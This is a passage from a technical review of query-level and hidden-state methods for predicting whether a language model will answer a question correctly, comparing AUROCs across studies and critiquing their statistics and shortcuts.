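TruthfulQA is also the only dataset where Chen and colleagues used 100 labelled questions to centre Internal Confidence's weights, and they made no such adjustment to P(Yes). They could probably have used the same questions to find that P(Yes) was ranking the queries backwards. Reversing it would give AUROCs of 60.4%, 56.7% and 57.4%, an average of 58.2%, compared with 59.2% for the tuned Internal Confidence. Neither reversing a score nor moving the centre is a sensible method for general use, because it isn't known in advance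 which questions rest on misconceptions.

Chen and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that Internal Confidence consistently outperforms the other query-level measures on these datasets. Among all the measures they tested, Internal Confidence had the highest AUROC in four of these nine combinations of model and dataset, and in four of the nine on the original datasets. Query perplexity did not have the highest AUROC in any of the eighteen.

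Some of these differences are too small to matter. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error, but for a measure near chance the standard error of the AUROC is roughly

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

where n<sub>1</sub> is the number of answerable queries and n<sub>0</sub> the number of unanswerable ones. With the 9,000 trivia questions left after validation, split evenly, this gives 0.6 points, or a 95% margin of about 1.2 points either way. SimpleQA is less favourable because small models get so few of its questions right. If Llama answered 200 of 4,000 correctly, the margin would be about 4 points either way, which covers the whole gap between its P(Yes) and Internal Confidence. Two measures scored on the same queries share some of their chance error, so a comparison between them can be more precise than this, but a 2-point gap on SimpleQA is still weak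 evidence.

### Measures that wait for the answer

Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that Internal Confidence still lags behind answer-level measures. On Qwen2.5 14B, it beat only one of eight answer-level measures on trivia and one on science questions, but it beat seven on maths. They describe its maths score as the best result, although the probability of the whole answer scored better in their table.

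The only measure it beat on every dataset was P(True), which asks the model whether an answer it has just given is correct. P(True) had an AUROC of 65.2% on trivia, 60.4% on science and 65.2% on maths. P(Yes), which asks before the model answers, had 67.8%, 60.0% and 55.0%. Seeing its own answer therefore did not help Qwen judge itself on short factual questions, but it did help on maths, where a written solution contains steps that the model can check.

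### What the input alone can predict

How much an estimator loses by judging early is partly a mathematical question. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, treat uncertainty as a forecast that improves with every token the model writes. Let U be 1 if the answer turns out wrong and 0 if it is right. The best possible forecast from the information available after t tokens is

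$$M_t = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{query and first } t \text{ tokens}]$$

M<sub>0</sub> is the best forecast from the query alone. The loss from stopping at token τ instead of waiting until the last token, T, is the expected sum of the squared changes that the forecast would still have made:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(M_T - M_\tau)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=\tau+1}^{T}(M_t - M_{t-1})^2\right]$$

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering a query wrongly. Three times out of four the answer begins with "Paris", and the chance of an error drops to 20%. Otherwise it begins with "Lyon", and an error is certain. Before the first token, the best forecast has a mean squared error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Waiting for that token reduces the error by the expected squared change in the forecast, which is 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.12, so the error halves. If the first token hardly ever changed the forecast,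 waiting would barely reduce the error.

This also limits the AUROC that query-level measures can reach when the model samples its answers at random, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. If half the queries have a 70% chance of a correct answer and half have a 30% chance, an estimator that knew those chances exactly would have an AUROC of only 70%, because nothing in the query determines which answer the model will draw. Greedy decoding removes this limit, since each query then has only one answer. AUROCs from the two kinds of experiment are therefore not directly comparable.

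Zhu and colleagues built MetaUE, which estimates a model's uncertainty from the prompt alone. A separate two-billion-parameter embedding model turns the prompt into a vector, and a small network predicts an uncertainty score from it. MetaUE doesn't use the answering model's hidden states. Its only information about that model comes from its training targets, which are uncertainty scores computed from the model's answers.

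Logit Magnitude is calculated from the raw scores that the model gives its top candidate tokens before softmax. Large positive scores count as uncertainty, and the measure averages the highest few values in the answer. It needs no reference answers, and it can stop early once a set number of new tokens have not added a value to that group.

The test covered three sets of questions about a supplied text: CoQA (conversations about a passage), NewsQA (news articles) and emrQA (medical records). MetaUE had these AUROCs on two models with four billion parameters:

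| Model | CoQA | NewsQA | emrQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 4B | 70.9% | 61.7% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 72.4% | 71.7% | 73.3% |

For Qwen3.5, applying Logit Magnitude to part of the answer gave 79.1% on CoQA and 75.0% on NewsQA, which was 6.7 and 3.3 points higher than judging from the prompt. However, the early-stopping rule used most of the answer, averaging 16.3 of 19.4 tokens on CoQA and 11.7 of 15.7 on NewsQA.

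Measures that used more computation were not always better. On NewsQA with Gemma 4, semantic entropy generated about 210 tokens per question and had an AUROC of 61.2%, slightly below the 61.7% of MetaUE, which generated none. MetaUE did worse on the older Llama 3 models, with an AUROC of 58.2% on NewsQA for the 8B version. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the embedding model suits newer models better and that NewsQA's long passages create uncertainty that a single vector can't capture.

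Much of what MetaUE learns seems to concern the prompt rather than a particular model. When Zhu and colleagues trained it on Gemma's scores and used it to predict Qwen's errors, the AUROCs were 70.5% to 72.3%, close to the 71.7% to 73.3% from training on Qwen's own scores. Training on Qwen's scores to predict Gemma's errors worked less well, with AUROCs of 57.6% to 67.5%, against 61.7% to 71.9% from training on Gemma's own scores. Training Qwen's estimator on one of the two general datasets and testing it on the other reduced its AUROC only slightly, but training it on medical records and testing it on CoQA reduced its AUROC from 72.4% to 58.4%.

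These results are weaker evidence about stored knowledge than Chen and colleagues' results, because the answer is in the text supplied with the question. The labels come from Rouge-L with a cut-off of 0.3, so MetaUE could score better by recognising questions that lead to long answers. Zhu and colleagues did not test query perplexity or P(Yes), so it is unclear whether a trained estimator was needed to reach 70%.

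### Newer models

A probe on the answering model's hidden states can still do better than measures based on the words of the question, even on a recent reasoning model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the last few tokens before the model replies. They compared the probes with question length and with TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives more weight to rare ones. Their models included GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort.

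The table shows the AUROCs on maths problems. A problem counts as solved for GPT-OSS if the most common of five answers is right, and for the Qwen models if the greedy answer is right.

| Model | Problems solved | Linear probe | TF-IDF | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 72.4% | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80.9% | 79% | 68% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.5% | 68% | 63% | 73% |
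| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6% | 78% | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | 70% | 63% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | 64% | 58% | 46% |

The probe beat TF-IDF in every row, by 5 to 20 points, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B question length was a better predictor than either. This may also help explain why summed surprisal did well in Chen and colleagues' maths test, since the sum tends to be higher for longer questions.

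The probe got worse as GPT-OSS reasoned for longer. One possible explanation, based on Zhu and colleagues' formula, is that longer reasoning leaves more room for the outcome to change after the question. But TF-IDF also fell, by 10 points, so the failures that remained at high effort were harder to predict from the question. A small non-linear network rose from 67% at medium effort to 76% at high effort, which Lugoloobi and colleagues take as a sign that the information is still present in a less accessible form. The rise could also be noise, because each figure is an average over three test sets, and one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems.

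On programming problems, the linear probe's AUROC for GPT-OSS was 67% to 71%, compared with 60% to 64% for question length. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not include query perplexity or a self-assessment prompt as baselines, so the study gives a newer result for probes but doesn't show how far the two older measures would trail them on the same problems.

An estimator may not need hidden states from the model that will answer. Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*, use the hidden states of a separate four-billion-parameter model to predict whether GPT-OSS and DeepSeek models will succeed, mainly to choose the cheapest one for each query. In a similar earlier test, Ji and colleagues replaced Llama 2's hidden states with those of Mistral 7B, and the accuracy of predicting Llama 2's hallucinations fell by only 1.6 to 3.8 points on four tasks.

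## Why hidden-state methods do better, and where they fail

Hidden-state probes usually outscore perplexity and self-assessment prompts. The simplest explanation is that hidden states contain information about the model's knowledge that never reaches its output. Training could also explain the gap, since a probe learns from thousands of graded answers and could learn from them that a model does badly on chemistry or well on yes-or-no questions. Self-assessment prompts normally use no graded answers, and perplexity uses them only to set a threshold. These two baselines may also be weak measures of uncertainty, since perplexity mostly measures wording and a self-assessment prompt may measure how readily the model attempts an answer.

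### What labelled examples add

Graded answers can improve a probe much more than they can improve perplexity or P(Yes). Those two measures give each query a single number, and the grades can only help set a threshold for that number or show that its ranking should be reversed. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, and a probe can learn from the grades which combination of them correlates with correct answers.

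Comparing two studies suggests that much of a trained probe's lead over self-assessment prompts comes from its training on labels. Internal Confidence uses hidden states but no training, and in Chen and colleagues' tests on trivia, science and maths, its AUROC ranged from slightly below that of P(Yes) to 13 points above it. The trained probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested had a larger lead on trivia questions, with an AUROC 12 to 30 points higher than that of the confidence the models stated as a percentage. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and prompts.

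### A classifier that reads only the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the labels and removing the hidden states. They used a separate OpenAI embedding model to turn each question into 3,072 numbers, which contain no information about how Llama or Mistral processes it. They then trained two classifiers on these numbers, using the grades on each language model's TriviaQA answers as labels. One was a logistic regression, and the other used boosted trees, a more flexible method in which each small decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

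They tested these classifiers, the probe and the models' stated confidence on new TriviaQA questions and on five other datasets. Notable People asks for birth years, Cities asks which country a city is in, and Medals asks which country won an Olympic event. The other two contain simple arithmetic and the word problems of GSM8K. These are the average AUROCs for the six models, calculated from the published results:

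| Test questions | Logistic regression on the text | Boosted trees on the text | Stated confidence | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81% | 86% | 57% | 78% |
| Notable People | 66% | 57% | 58% | 75% |
| Cities | 68% | 63% | 63% | 84% |
| Medals | 61% | 55% | 55% | 66% |
| Simple arithmetic | 44% | 45% | 61% | 83% |
| GSM8K | 57% | 54% | 54% | 56% |

On TriviaQA, logistic regression on the question text beat the hidden-state probe for every model except Llama 3.3 70B, and boosted trees beat it for all six, by 3 to 11 points. These classifiers, trained only on labeled question text, outscored stated confidence by 24 to 29 points on average. So when a probe beats a prompt on the kind of question it was trained on, this does not show that the hidden states contain information about what the model knows.

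The probe did much better than the text classifiers on unfamiliar factual questions. In the paper's results table, it beat the better of logistic regression and stated confidence by about 6 to 12 points on Notable People and 7 to 22 points on Cities. The paper's text gives different ranges, 10–22 and 5–18 points respectively. The lead was smaller on Medals, where the probe did worse than logistic regression for Qwen 2.5 7B (58.6% against 62.2%).

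Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the text classifiers relied on patterns specific to TriviaQA, while the probe found a signal about the model itself. This is the best evidence in the comparison that hidden states contain more than the question does. But the probe also used a simpler method, the difference between two averages rather than logistic regression or boosted trees. Comparing logistic regression with boosted trees shows that a more flexible classifier can do better on TriviaQA and worse elsewhere, so some of the probe's advantage on new datasets could come from its simplicity. Applying the probe's method to the text embeddings would show how much, but the paper doesn't report that test.

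Stated confidence clearly succeeded in one case, simple arithmetic, where Llama 3.3 70B's percentages had an AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 83.5% for the probe. The difficulty of a sum is largely visible in its numbers, so the model could judge it without having to assess whether it had stored a fact. Its stated confidence also beat logistic regression on every dataset except TriviaQA. Llama 3.3 70B was by far the largest model in the study, so prompts may become more competitive as models grow, though one model is little evidence for a trend.

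No method worked on GSM8K, where every AUROC was between about 50% and 60%. Training the probe on more trivia questions did not help, but training it on GSM8K raised its accuracy at predicting success from about 50% to between 65% and 67%. These accuracies seem to give right and wrong answers equal weight, so 50% is chance. The hidden states therefore contain some information about success on GSM8K's word problems, but not along the direction that predicts success on trivia.

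Directions learned from the smaller datasets, except Cities and Notable People, were mostly at right angles to one another, so a high score on one implied little about the score on another. A probe trained on a narrow set of questions may learn what makes those questions hard instead of a general signal of whether the model can answer correctly. TriviaQA's direction transferred best, probably because the dataset covers many topics.

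A probe's threshold may not transfer to a new kind of question even when its ranking does. The TriviaQA probe for Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 84.0% on Cities, but its accuracy was 50.0% with the threshold from TriviaQA. A probe and threshold fitted on Cities reached an accuracy of 77.4%. The TriviaQA probe ranked the Cities questions well but must have put nearly all of them on the same side of the threshold. A developer who uses a probe on a new kind of question therefore needs some labelled examples of that kind, at least to reset the threshold.

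### Topics and formats that go wrong

Seo and colleagues tried to measure how much of a probe's performance comes from the question alone. Their Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE) is the score of a classifier that has to predict one model's errors from another model's representation of the question. They used a small text encoder, sBERT, on the assumption that it can recognise a question's topic and format but knows too little to answer it. Subtracting this score from the probe's gives an estimate of what the model's own state contributes:

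$$A(\text{model's state}) \approx A(\text{probe on hidden states}) - \underbrace{A(\text{classifier on sBERT vectors})}_{\text{AQE}}$$

Here A is a measure of performance, such as AUROC. Both classifiers have the same design and learn from the same labels.

They describe three main shortcuts that such a classifier can use:

- **Incomplete answer keys.** One dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" gets the label "hallucinated", so a probe can learn that questions about a person's field usually go wrong.
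- **Topic.** If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe can score well by flagging every history question. It will then flag a question about Abraham Lincoln even if the model knows the answer.
- **Question type.** A guess at a yes-or-no question is right about half the time. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, Llama 3 8B got 72.8% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 40.1% of those with a numerical answer.

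To see what happens without these shortcuts, Seo and colleagues removed yes-or-no and numerical questions from Mintaka and tested the classifiers on domains that were absent from their training data. They did the same with the domains of ParaRel, a set of short factual prompts, and of Explain, which asks for a description of a person, place or thing. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3 8B:

| Dataset | Domains in the test | Probe | sBERT (AQE) | Difference |
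|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Familiar | 88.76% | 82.61% | 6.15 |
| ParaRel | New | 70.34% | 57.55% | 12.79 |
| Mintaka | Familiar | 75.70% | 64.06% | 11.64 |
| Mintaka | New | 72.79% | 61.62% | 11.17 |
| Explain | Familiar | 84.68% | 69.40% | 15.28 |
| Explain | New | 68.55% | 61.89% | 6.66 |

On familiar ParaRel domains, a system that had no information about Llama scored within about 6 points of the probe. On new domains, both scores dropped sharply and the difference doubled. Seo and colleagues take this as a sign that probes make more use of information about the model when the shortcuts are unavailable.

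The probe's larger gain over sBERT on new domains may only reflect the AUROC scale. AUROC cannot exceed 100%, so the probe could gain at most 17.39 points on the familiar domains and 42.45 on the new ones. It gained 35% of those points on the familiar domains and 30% on the new ones. On Mintaka the shares were 32% and 29%. By this measure, the hidden states added about the same amount on familiar and new domains for short factual questions. On Explain the share fell from 50% to 17%, so most of what the probe had learned there was specific to the training domains.

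The result of the subtraction also depends on which text encoder is used. On TriviaQA, the boosted trees that used OpenAI's embeddings outscored the hidden-state probe by almost 9 points on average. Subtracting their score from the probe's would leave the hidden states contributing about −9 points, but an amount of information can't be negative. The classifiers in that comparison also differed in design, a difference AQE is meant to avoid, but a stronger encoder than sBERT could still raise the AQE and shrink the part credited to the model.

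A text encoder can learn from the labels that Llama 3 8B often fails on history questions, but this is still a fact about Llama. Removing this information makes sense when studying self-knowledge, but a developer deciding when to run a search may be happy to use it, provided that future users ask the same kinds of question.

Neither Seo and colleagues nor Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested query perplexity, so the evidence on shortcuts mostly concerns the gap between probes and prompts.

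### What reaches the output

Hidden states seem to contain information that the output loses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, asked Llama 2 7B whether statements such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" were accurate. About half of the statements were true. Whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher probability was the right answer 61.66% of the time. Neural networks given the middle-layer hidden states for the same prompt were right 79.38% of the time, even on topics they had not been trained on.

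But only the networks, not the yes-or-no reply, used labels. If Llama 2 leaned towards "Yes" for every statement, fitting a threshold for its probability of "Yes" on the same labels could have reduced the difference. The experiment therefore shows that the hidden states contain information that the choice between "Yes" and "No" doesn't, but the probabilities behind that choice may also contain it.

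Seo and colleagues found that output probabilities can beat a probe when the prompt asks for an answer instead of a self-assessment. They told the model to answer in only one word, then averaged the probabilities of the likeliest candidates for the first token. The number of candidates, between 1 and 30, came from the training data. This still counts as a query-level measure, because the model doesn't have to write anything. These are the AUROCs on new domains:

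| Model and dataset | Probe | First-token probabilities, normal prompt | First-token probabilities, one-word prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ParaRel | 70.34% | 59.51% | 73.12% |
| Llama 3 8B, Mintaka | 72.79% | 69.23% | 75.51% |
| Llama 3 70B, ParaRel | 68.66% | 59.92% | 74.51% |
| Llama 3 70B, Mintaka | 71.03% | 66.35% | 72.46% |

The one-word instruction helps because a normal reply often begins with "The" or repeats the name in the question, and the model can assign those words a high probability whether or not it knows the answer. With the instruction, the first token is more likely to be part of the answer itself.

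These results suggest that the output contains the information but the usual baselines measure the wrong thing. "Can you answer this?" invites the model to judge the kind of question or its own readiness to help, whereas the first-token probabilities depend on which answers become most likely when the model tries to answer. A change of wording added 13.6 points for Llama 3 8B on ParaRel, more than the difference between the probe and the normal prompt.

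Hidden states seem to add a little to the one-word probabilities. For Llama 3 8B, a classifier that combined the two reached 76.09% on new ParaRel domains, 3 points more than the probabilities alone, although on Mintaka the combination was slightly worse (74.89%). On familiar ParaRel domains, the hidden-state probe scored 88.76% and the probabilities 69.23%. But sBERT scored 82.61% there, so much of the probe's lead comes from recognising the domain, which a few probabilities can't convey.

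### One model's hidden states, another model's errors

A probe that detected only what Llama 2 knows should lose most of its accuracy when it reads the hidden states of a different model. Ji and colleagues tried this by using Mistral 7B's hidden states to predict Llama 2's hallucinations:

| Task | Accuracy from Llama 2's hidden states | Accuracy from Mistral's hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
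| Question answering | 82.55% | 81.00% | 1.55 |
| Dialogue | 74.22% | 72.55% | 1.67 |
| Summarisation | 88.95% | 85.42% | 3.53 |
| Translation | 76.90% | 73.14% | 3.76 |

The paper does not describe how Ji and colleagues adapted the classifier to Mistral. Presumably they retrained it on Mistral's hidden states with Llama 2's labels, because the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state need not mean the same thing in both models.

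Both sets of hidden states may describe the question, which largely determines the label. The text-only classifiers support this reading, since they predict errors without any hidden states from the model that makes them. Alternatively, Mistral's hidden states may reflect what Mistral learned in training, which overlaps with what Llama 2 learned because the two models trained on similar web pages. If neither model has learned when a village school opened, Mistral's uncertainty predicts Llama 2's error well. Ji and colleagues favour something like the second reading, citing the models' similar architecture and data.

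Testing the probes only on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong could distinguish the two readings. A probe that detected Mistral's knowledge would tend to give high scores to the questions Mistral gets right, which are the ones Llama 2 gets wrong, so its AUROC for Llama 2's errors would fall below 50%. A probe that relied only on topic and format would be much closer to chance. A probe on Llama 2's own hidden states should stay above chance if it detects something specific to Llama 2. The published results combine these questions with those that both models get right or both get wrong, so they don't show which reading is correct.

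On either reading, using the answering model's own hidden states adds little, at most 3.76 points in these tests. Developers can therefore use a small open model to screen questions for a commercial one whose hidden states they can't read. The small difference also weakens the claim that the classifier shows a model assessing itself.

### Moving to another task

Ji and colleagues also trained the classifier on one kind of task and tested it on datasets or tasks it had not trained on. The last column gives the F1 that a constant predictor with the same accuracy would get, calculated as in the main comparison:

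| Training task | Test | Accuracy | F1 | F1 of a constant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | New question-answering datasets | 73.32% | 64.79% | 62.03% |
| Question answering | ANAH | 78.83% | 78.56% | 69.50% |
| Translation | New translation datasets | 73.81% | 74.03% | 62.69% |
| Question answering | Translation | 65.10% | 51.34% | 51.34% |
| Translation | Question answering | 37.50% | 20.45% | 20.45% |

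In both cross-task tests, the classifier gave every query the same label. The classifier trained on question answering chose a label that happened to be right for 65.10% of translation queries. The classifier trained on translation chose the less common label for question answering, so always predicting the opposite would have been 62.5% accurate. Neither figure measures how well the classifiers distinguish easy queries from hard ones.

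Transfer to new question-answering datasets also looks weak. Accuracy is 73.32%, but the F1 is less than 3 points above that of a constant predictor, so the classifier must have given the great majority of queries the same label. It did distinguish between queries on new translation datasets and on ANAH, a question-answering dataset with annotated hallucinations in model responses. However, Ji and colleagues don't say that Llama 2 wrote the responses in ANAH. If other models wrote them, the classifier was again predicting other models' errors, which would fit a question-side explanation.

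Ji and colleagues conclude that hidden states share features within a task but not across tasks. Their results don't quite establish the lack of sharing across tasks, because the classifier may have ranked the translation queries sensibly while putting all of them on one side of its threshold, as happened with Ministral 8B on Cities. An AUROC would have shown whether the ranking or only the threshold had failed.

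A prompt may help a probe to transfer. Zhang and colleagues suspected that ordinary hidden states mix information about truth with a lot of information about the topic. They therefore put each statement into a question, "Does the statement '[statement]' accurately reflect the truth?", and trained their detectors on the hidden states for the last token of that question. They trained on one of six topics, such as animals or chemical elements, and tested on the other five. These are the average accuracies for Llama 2 7B:

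| Detector | Layer | Statement alone | Statement inside the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Last | 55.72% | 75.24% |
| Neural network | Last | 65.63% | 77.35% |
| Difference of averages | Middle | 51.66% | 79.24% |
| Neural network | Middle | 57.66% | 79.38% |

Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement by comparing the direction from false to true statements in each topic. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between topics ranged from 0.25 to 0.70 for the statements alone, and from 0.73 to 0.85 when a similar question followed the statement. With the question, a direction learned from statements about animals was much closer to the one needed for statements about cities.

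They also proposed a way to choose the prompt, based on how much of the variation in the hidden states lies along the direction θ from false to true:

$$R = \frac{\theta^T\Sigma\,\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2\,\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

Σ is the covariance of the hidden states, and its trace, tr(Σ), is their total variance. R correlated with accuracy at 0.77, but this includes the statements without any prompt, which had the lowest R and the lowest accuracy. Among the ten prompts alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.56, so R is a less reliable guide to choosing between prompts than 0.77 implies.

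The benefit also depended on grammar. When the neural network was trained on plain affirmative statements, the prompt raised its accuracy on negated statements from 48.64% to 73.45%, and on pairs joined by "and" from 51.96% to 75.29%. On pairs joined by "or", accuracy remained near chance, at 53.29%.

All of these detectors judge a finished statement, which gives the model something to evaluate. In a more realistic test, the detectors judged Llama 2's own answers to TruthfulQA, and adding the prompt raised the neural network's AUROC by 3 to 6 points. Zhang and colleagues did not test the detectors on questions the model had yet to answer. The same approach could work there, by asking the model "Can you answer this?", as Internal Confidence does, and training a probe on the resulting hidden states.

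### Recall and truth

Even a probe that transfers well may detect something other than correctness. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge about the subject, which it can do even when its answer is false. For example, Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but many texts connect him with Chicago. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is using a strong learned association. If it has learned nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston, it may complete the same sentence about her with a plausible city.

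To separate these cases, they turned facts from Wikidata into 12,293 unfinished sentences and had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete them. For each wrong answer, they ran the model again while blocking attention to the subject's name, so that information about Obama, say, could not reach the end of the sentence. They then compared the next-token probabilities with and without the block, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

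$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A large JS value means the answer depended heavily on the name. The researchers called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its JS value was above the average for correct answers, and an unassociated one otherwise. Llama 3 gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

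They then trained separate classifiers to distinguish each kind of hallucination from correct answers. Each classifier learned from 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, and the results are averages over five random splits of the data. These are the AUROCs:

| Measure | Llama 3, associated | Llama 3, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the name | 65% | 91% | 57% | 81% |
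| Attention to the name | 58% | 92% | 58% | 87% |
| Hidden state of the last token | 69% | 93% | 63% | 92% |
| Probability of the answer | 49% | 86% | 46% | 89% |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 48% | 87% | 52% | 84% |

Every measure detected unassociated hallucinations well, even page views, which don't depend on the model. For associated hallucinations, answer probability and page views performed close to chance, and the best probe reached only 69%.

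In Llama 3's early layers, the last-token hidden states were similar for all sentences. By layer 25, their average cosine similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, because each state now contained information about its own subject. Among unassociated hallucinations, it was still about 0.5. This suggests why a probe can recognise a sentence about which the model has retrieved little information. The hidden states of associated hallucinations, however, overlap with those of correct answers.

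Part of this result follows from the way Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They count an error as an associated hallucination only if it depends on the subject's name more than the average correct answer does, so any measure of that dependence will separate the two poorly. They acknowledge this for the attention results. As a more independent check, they corrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token, which affected correct answers and associated hallucinations in similar ways.

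The sorting also makes the experiment informative, because the wrong answers draw on stored associations at least as strongly as typical correct ones. If the hidden states had a clear separate signal for truth, a probe should still have found it. The 69% for Llama 3 is consistent with a weak signal. A probe with more training data or a different layer might find a stronger one. The last-token probe used only the final layer, and other studies have often found that middle layers work better.

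The finding matters most for questions about well-known subjects. Cheang and colleagues grouped subjects into three levels of popularity by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular group, 5% of Llama 3's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. For the most popular, the shares were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated hallucinations made up about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects but 29% of those on the most popular, which are probably the subjects people ask about most.

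An overall AUROC can hide this weakness. If associated hallucinations make up a share w of the errors, the AUROC of any single score is

$$\text{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{associated}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{unassociated}}$$

Suppose one probe had an AUROC of 69% on the errors a user is least likely to suspect and 93% on the other errors. If the first kind made up 16% of errors, as it did for Llama 3, the probe's overall AUROC would be 89%. With the 29% share found for popular subjects, it would be 86%. Either figure would look good in a comparison of methods, although the probe would do poorly on the first kind of error. Cheang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two kinds separately.

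The experiments tested two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on short factual completions. They did not include models that reason before answering, which might catch some false associations by recalling other facts. They also do not show whether asking a model directly about its confidence would work better, though P(Yes) did worse than chance on Chen and colleagues' questions about common misconceptions.

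Training the model to decline does not solve the problem either. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 to refuse 1,000 sentences that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had completed correctly. On new sentences, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations and 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the sentences it had previously completed correctly. When they trained it on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new ones. They suggest checking answers against retrieved documents or another outside source to catch errors like the one about Obama's birthplace. But a system that searches only when a hidden-state score is low would often skip that check, because false associations tend to get scores similar to those of facts.
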